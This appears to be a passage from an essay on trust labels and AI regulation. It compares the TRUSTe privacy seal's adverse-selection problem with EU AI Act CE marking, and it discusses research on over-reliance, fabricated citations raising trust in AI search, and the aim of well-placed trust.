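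A pass mark also treats a product that scores 80 the same as one that scores 90. Pfeuffer argues for labels with several grades, which show how far a product exceeds the minimum and prevent people from confusing it with one that hasn't been assessed. Trust followed the grades in the traffic-light experiment, but this shows only that people believe the labels, not that the labels are accurate.

### A seal that more bad websites carried

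In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals as an alternative to a general law on online privacy. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed its logo.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. The data came from the company SiteAdvisor and covered about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address into every form on a site and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used a separate virtual computer to install every program the site offered and scan for spyware.

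| Sites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor's data showed to be untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

The TRUSTe result held after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type. It also held among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

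A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's counts, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed shopper would have treated it as a slight warning. Real shoppers seem to have found seals reassuring. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

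Dubious sites had a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out, relying mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Economists call this adverse selection, which is related to Akerlof's lemons problem. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years and had decided that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything. One member distributed advertising software that reinstalled itself, disguised as a printer driver, after users removed it.

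None of the TRUSTe seal's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were. The early figures are approximate because Edelman judged the earlier members by how their sites behaved later. Edelman's explanation is that some users learn slowly, so later members kept benefiting from the good reputation of the first ones. A new AI label's reliability in its first year is therefore weak evidence of its reliability in its tenth.

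TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding in a blog post, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. These figures are evidence that TRUSTe did some vetting, but they don't show how many bad sites got through. Its better defence was that it certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, so a site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman accepts that the two standards differ, but argues that users read a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

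Some Europeans told the Eurobarometer that it was enough for a site to have a privacy policy. They gave the policy too much credit, because a privacy policy can allow a company to sell all their data.

BBBOnLine required much more. Applicants needed a satisfactory record of handling complaints and had to meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate, though the difference could be due to chance. Strict requirements can make a label accurate but leave it covering too few products to help most buyers. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the scheme to new ones.

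### Links that raise trust even when they are wrong

AI companies can add signs of reliability to their products without outside certification. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) is the best test of these signs. Li and Aral studied search tools that answer questions in their own words. They showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people who matched the US adult population, on nine topics such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral kept the text of each answer the same and randomly varied what appeared around it.

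| Addition to the AI's answer | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Links to real, relevant sources | Higher |
| Links that were broken, invalid or made up | Higher, by about as much |
| Colours showing how certain the model was | Lower, even when some passages had the colour for high certainty |
| A high share of users who "found this helpful", compared with a low share | Higher |
| An explanation of how the tool works | No change on average |

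Links work like the TRUSTe seal. People took them as a sign that somebody had done the research, and false links were as convincing as true ones. The effect was largest among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

Of the additions, only the colours were meant to show people which parts of an answer to believe, and they lowered trust across the board. A company that wants users to trust its product therefore has a reason to add links, whatever their quality, and to leave out honest warnings. A government that judges an AI law by its effect on average trust has the same incentive. A legal duty to show sources, without a duty to check them, would probably raise trust without changing accuracy.

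Participants who trusted the AI's answers more clicked on more results but spent less time on them. This is a correlation, so something else about these people may explain both. People who saw links spent longer on the results than people who saw the same answer without links. Links may therefore encourage some checking, but not enough for false links to lower trust in the answer.

Li and Aral's experiment measured only ratings of single answers, and none of its nine questions was as ordinary as how to fix a tap. Their finding that people trusted AI answers less than identical text they believed came from a normal search held up less well in one of their statistical checks. The results on links and colours were not affected.

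### Relying on AI without checking it

Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Only half of students regularly examined the output critically, and four in five said they put less effort into their studies because they could rely on AI.

Many people who use AI say they are unwilling to trust it. Their answers may show too little trust, but some of them rely on AI too much in practice. A law that raised stated trust might not change this over-reliance, or might make it worse.

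The survey is better evidence that unchecked use of AI is common than that it is unwise, because it doesn't show how often people skipped the check or for which tasks. Leaving a birthday message unchecked is harmless, and even for code, skipping the check can be sensible if the tool is usually right and checking is slow. One mistake in a year of use doesn't prove that a worker relied on AI too much, since people also make mistakes without it.

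Some of this confidence may rest on imagined protections. Pfeuffer notes that people often assume, without good grounds, that safeguards already exist for AI in areas such as healthcare and hiring. If so, people can be falsely reassured even without a certificate or a law. A safety law could then help by making products as safe as people already believed they were, without changing anyone's trust.

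The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output. But *Regulating for trust* rated awareness measures among the weaker ways for a law to influence trust in AI, and the survey figures give little reason to expect overseers to be careful.

Human oversight can also create false assurance. In a Japanese experiment by Aoki, more people trusted an AI-assisted plan for nursing care when told that a human remained part of the decision. That trust is reasonable if the human reviews the plan properly. But if a benefits system gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong and the official who approves them examines only one in three, about seven errors still get through. An applicant who has heard that a person reviews every case may expect none.

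### What a CE mark on an AI system will mean

The letters CE appear on toys, kettles and many other products sold in the EU. They are the maker's declaration that the product meets the applicable EU rules, and they do not mean that a government agency has approved it. High-risk AI systems will need the mark once the postponed duties apply. Online software can carry it in digital form.

The mark on an AI system will mean that the provider declares the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The mark will not show how often the system is right. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to state the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Those instructions go to the employer or hospital that buys the system, so the job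 applicant or patient will rarely see them.

Who does the checking before sale depends on the type of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or judging credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, and otherwise an outside body |
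| AI in a product that other EU law already sends to an outside body, as it does many medical devices | An outside body |

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are testing organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has approved. When one takes part, its identification number follows the letters CE. Someone who overlooks the number and sees only the familiar letters therefore could not tell a tested system from a self-assessed one.

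Self-assessment makes the mark look like the TRUSTe seal, but providers who break their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, and authorities can inspect systems after sale and take them off the market. TRUSTe's members risked little more than losing the logo.

The other difference is that the mark is compulsory. Every high-risk system on the market has to carry it, so dubious firms can't gain an edge by seeking it out, and buyers can't use it to choose between two high-risk systems. If all four makers in the example signed the declaration and nobody checked, people would trust all four equally and the slope would be zero. If regulators enforced a minimum reliability of 80, the makers of the two worst systems would have to improve or withdraw them, and buyers could sensibly trust any system left on sale. A compulsory mark makes trust accurate by changing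 the products, so it works only if regulators enforce it.

People could also be misled when they compare marked and unmarked products. A spellchecker will have no CE mark for AI because nobody considers it high-risk, while a tool that screens job applicants will have one. Anyone who takes the mark as a sign of the safer product would conclude that the screening tool is safer than the spellchecker.

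### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The best-known criticism of the Act on this point comes from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They noticed that the Commission's draft promised "a high level of trustworthiness" through assessments before sale, which depended on whether the remaining risks were "acceptable". The draft therefore treated a system with acceptable risks as trustworthy, which they think is a mistake for three main reasons.

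Deciding what risk is acceptable is a value judgement. An engineer can measure that a hiring tool wrongly rejects four qualified applicants in every hundred, but whether that is acceptable depends on who they are, what happens to them and who gains. The Act leaves most such judgements to the provider, which wants to sell the tool. The draft Act defined roles for providers, users and inspectors but none for the people the AI makes decisions about.

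Laux and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a continuing process of controls, communication and accountability that covers both the AI and the institution using it. On this view, nobody can fully establish that a product is trustworthy before it reaches the market. A benefits system may work well in a pilot and badly once an overstretched office depends on it.

Finally, the Act may need the trust it is supposed to create. Studies find that people who trust the institutions managing a technology also find its risks more acceptable, but researchers disagree about whether the trust causes the acceptance or the reverse. If trust comes first, people will accept the Act's judgments about AI only if they already trust the institutions behind it.

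Laux and colleagues worry about the notified bodies too. Providers pay these bodies and can choose among them, so a body that fails too many systems may lose customers. TRUSTe had the same incentive to approve applicants, because it earned a fee only for the sites it certified.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) gives a more favourable reading of the Act, focusing on AI in healthcare. Like Knowles and Richards, Ho and Caals think that trust can rest on a whole set of arrangements. A patient relies on a hospital in which nurses, pharmacists and doctors each have a defined part and know what the others do. Ho and Caals see the Act as a similar arrangement for AI, in which providers, users and authorities share the work of checking, and signs such as the CE mark save everyone else from repeating it. They add that the Act has separate rules for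 supervised trials of new systems, where the usual signs are not enough, so its drafters knew that the signs had limits.

This addresses the complaint that ordinary people have no way to judge AI, but not the complaint about who does the judging. In their hospital example, Ho and Caals accept that a patient could reasonably distrust a hospital with complete, up-to-date procedures if the patient doubted that the staff would follow them. Critics have the same doubt about companies that assess themselves.

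Laux and colleagues also wrote about the 2021 draft. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions made about them using high-risk systems. It also requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. So the people affected now have a role, though providers still assess their own systems in most Annex III categories.

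Another reply is that every safety law has to set a level of acceptable risk. Regulators who certify planes or approve medicines do this too, since nobody can build an aircraft that never crashes. Laux and colleagues' argument is therefore weaker against setting that level than against calling everything that meets it trustworthy. If the Act promised only minimum safety, much of the criticism would no longer apply. The remaining criticism would be that makers assess most high-risk AI themselves, whereas an agency assesses new medicines.

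The Act also gives regulators little reason to find out whether people trust the right systems. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act aims to promote trustworthy AI but sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. If every high-risk system in Europe met the standard but the public trusted only the worst of them, the Act could still have achieved its stated safety purposes.

### When people avoid systems that would help them

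Distrust of a safe AI system can do as much damage as trust in an unsafe one, though most critics of AI labels worry about over-trust. Suppose doctors working alone find 80 of every 100 cancers in a set of scans, and would find 90 with a good AI tool. Patients who refuse the tool lose 10 early diagnoses per 100 cancers. If a bad tool instead replaces the doctors and finds only 60, patients who accept it lose 20.

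The harm in each case depends on how the AI compares with the alternative, not only on its reliability. A tool that finds 60 of every 100 cancers is a bad choice for a patient with a good hospital nearby, but it could be the best option available to a patient with no doctor. Calibrated trust can therefore include using a less reliable system when the alternatives are worse.

Lobel (2023), in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, argues that policy should aim for the right amount and kind of trust in AI, and so should treat too little trust as a problem as well as too much. In another field, some Europeans showed too little trust when they turned away from AstraZeneca's vaccine after the EU's drug regulator had backed it.

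Losses of this kind are easy to miss. Someone harmed by a faulty AI system can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, but people rarely learn that a rejected tool would have found their cancer. Officials blamed only for the visible harm will tend to be too cautious, and supporters of the trust claim are right to want something to offset that caution.

However, under-trust of AI is more common for some tasks than others. Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, which they call algorithm aversion. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on AI in public services and found mixed results. In one study, people gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts of crime and world events than to human experts' forecasts. In another, Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to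 take a case to an algorithm, although they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

Low trust can also be justified. Laux and colleagues point out that groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably doubt signs of trustworthiness that everyone else accepts. Parents who went through the Dutch childcare benefits scandal have better evidence about government algorithms than survey respondents who have never dealt with one. Bareis adds that distrust can be useful to others, since wary citizens draw attention to bad systems and to regulators who have grown too close to an industry.

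General reassurance is a poor way to fix under-trust because it raises trust in bad systems as well as good ones. Information that helps people tell them apart addresses both under-trust and over-trust. In the four-system example, people initially trusted the two best systems far too little, and the tested label corrected much of that without leading anyone to use the worst one.

### O'Neill's case for well-placed trust

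The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the goal should be well-placed trust, given only to those who deserve it, rather than more trust. If a family trusts a swindler with its savings, a campaign to increase that trust would make things worse. As Ho and Caals summarise her argument, asking about trust is not fruitful without also asking about trustworthiness. People need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability to decide whether somebody deserves their trust.

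A government that adopted O'Neill's aim could not promise that safety rules would always increase adoption. A rule could succeed by persuading people to stop using something they had trusted too much, as an honest label would. Where people had been too wary of good systems, safety and adoption would still rise together. Where the two conflicted, the government would have to choose safety and accept slower growth.

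O'Neill's approach also sets a higher standard for transparency. Laux and colleagues draw on it to argue that publishing information is not enough if ordinary people can't understand it. They suggest telling people what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way. For example, a rejected borrower can use an explanation that €200 more in monthly income would have been enough, but can do nothing with a list of the model's parameters.

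Nobody has time to weigh evidence about every AI system, so Laux and colleagues, like Knowles and Richards, want people to be able to trust the people who check them. But judging an auditor may be no easier than judging the software. Laux and colleagues suggest that people could look at whether a developer is willing to submit its system to outside review. Anyone can understand that sign, but TRUSTe's members had also submitted to a kind of outside review, so it is informative only if the reviewer regularly fails applicants.

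Edelman proposed making reviewers stricter by holding them liable for careless certificates and publishing complaints about the firms they certify. The AI Act partly does this by requiring most notified bodies to carry liability insurance. A body that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to turn some paying customers away. But this incentive applies only to systems that an outside body assesses, and for most uses in Annex III the provider is the only assessor.
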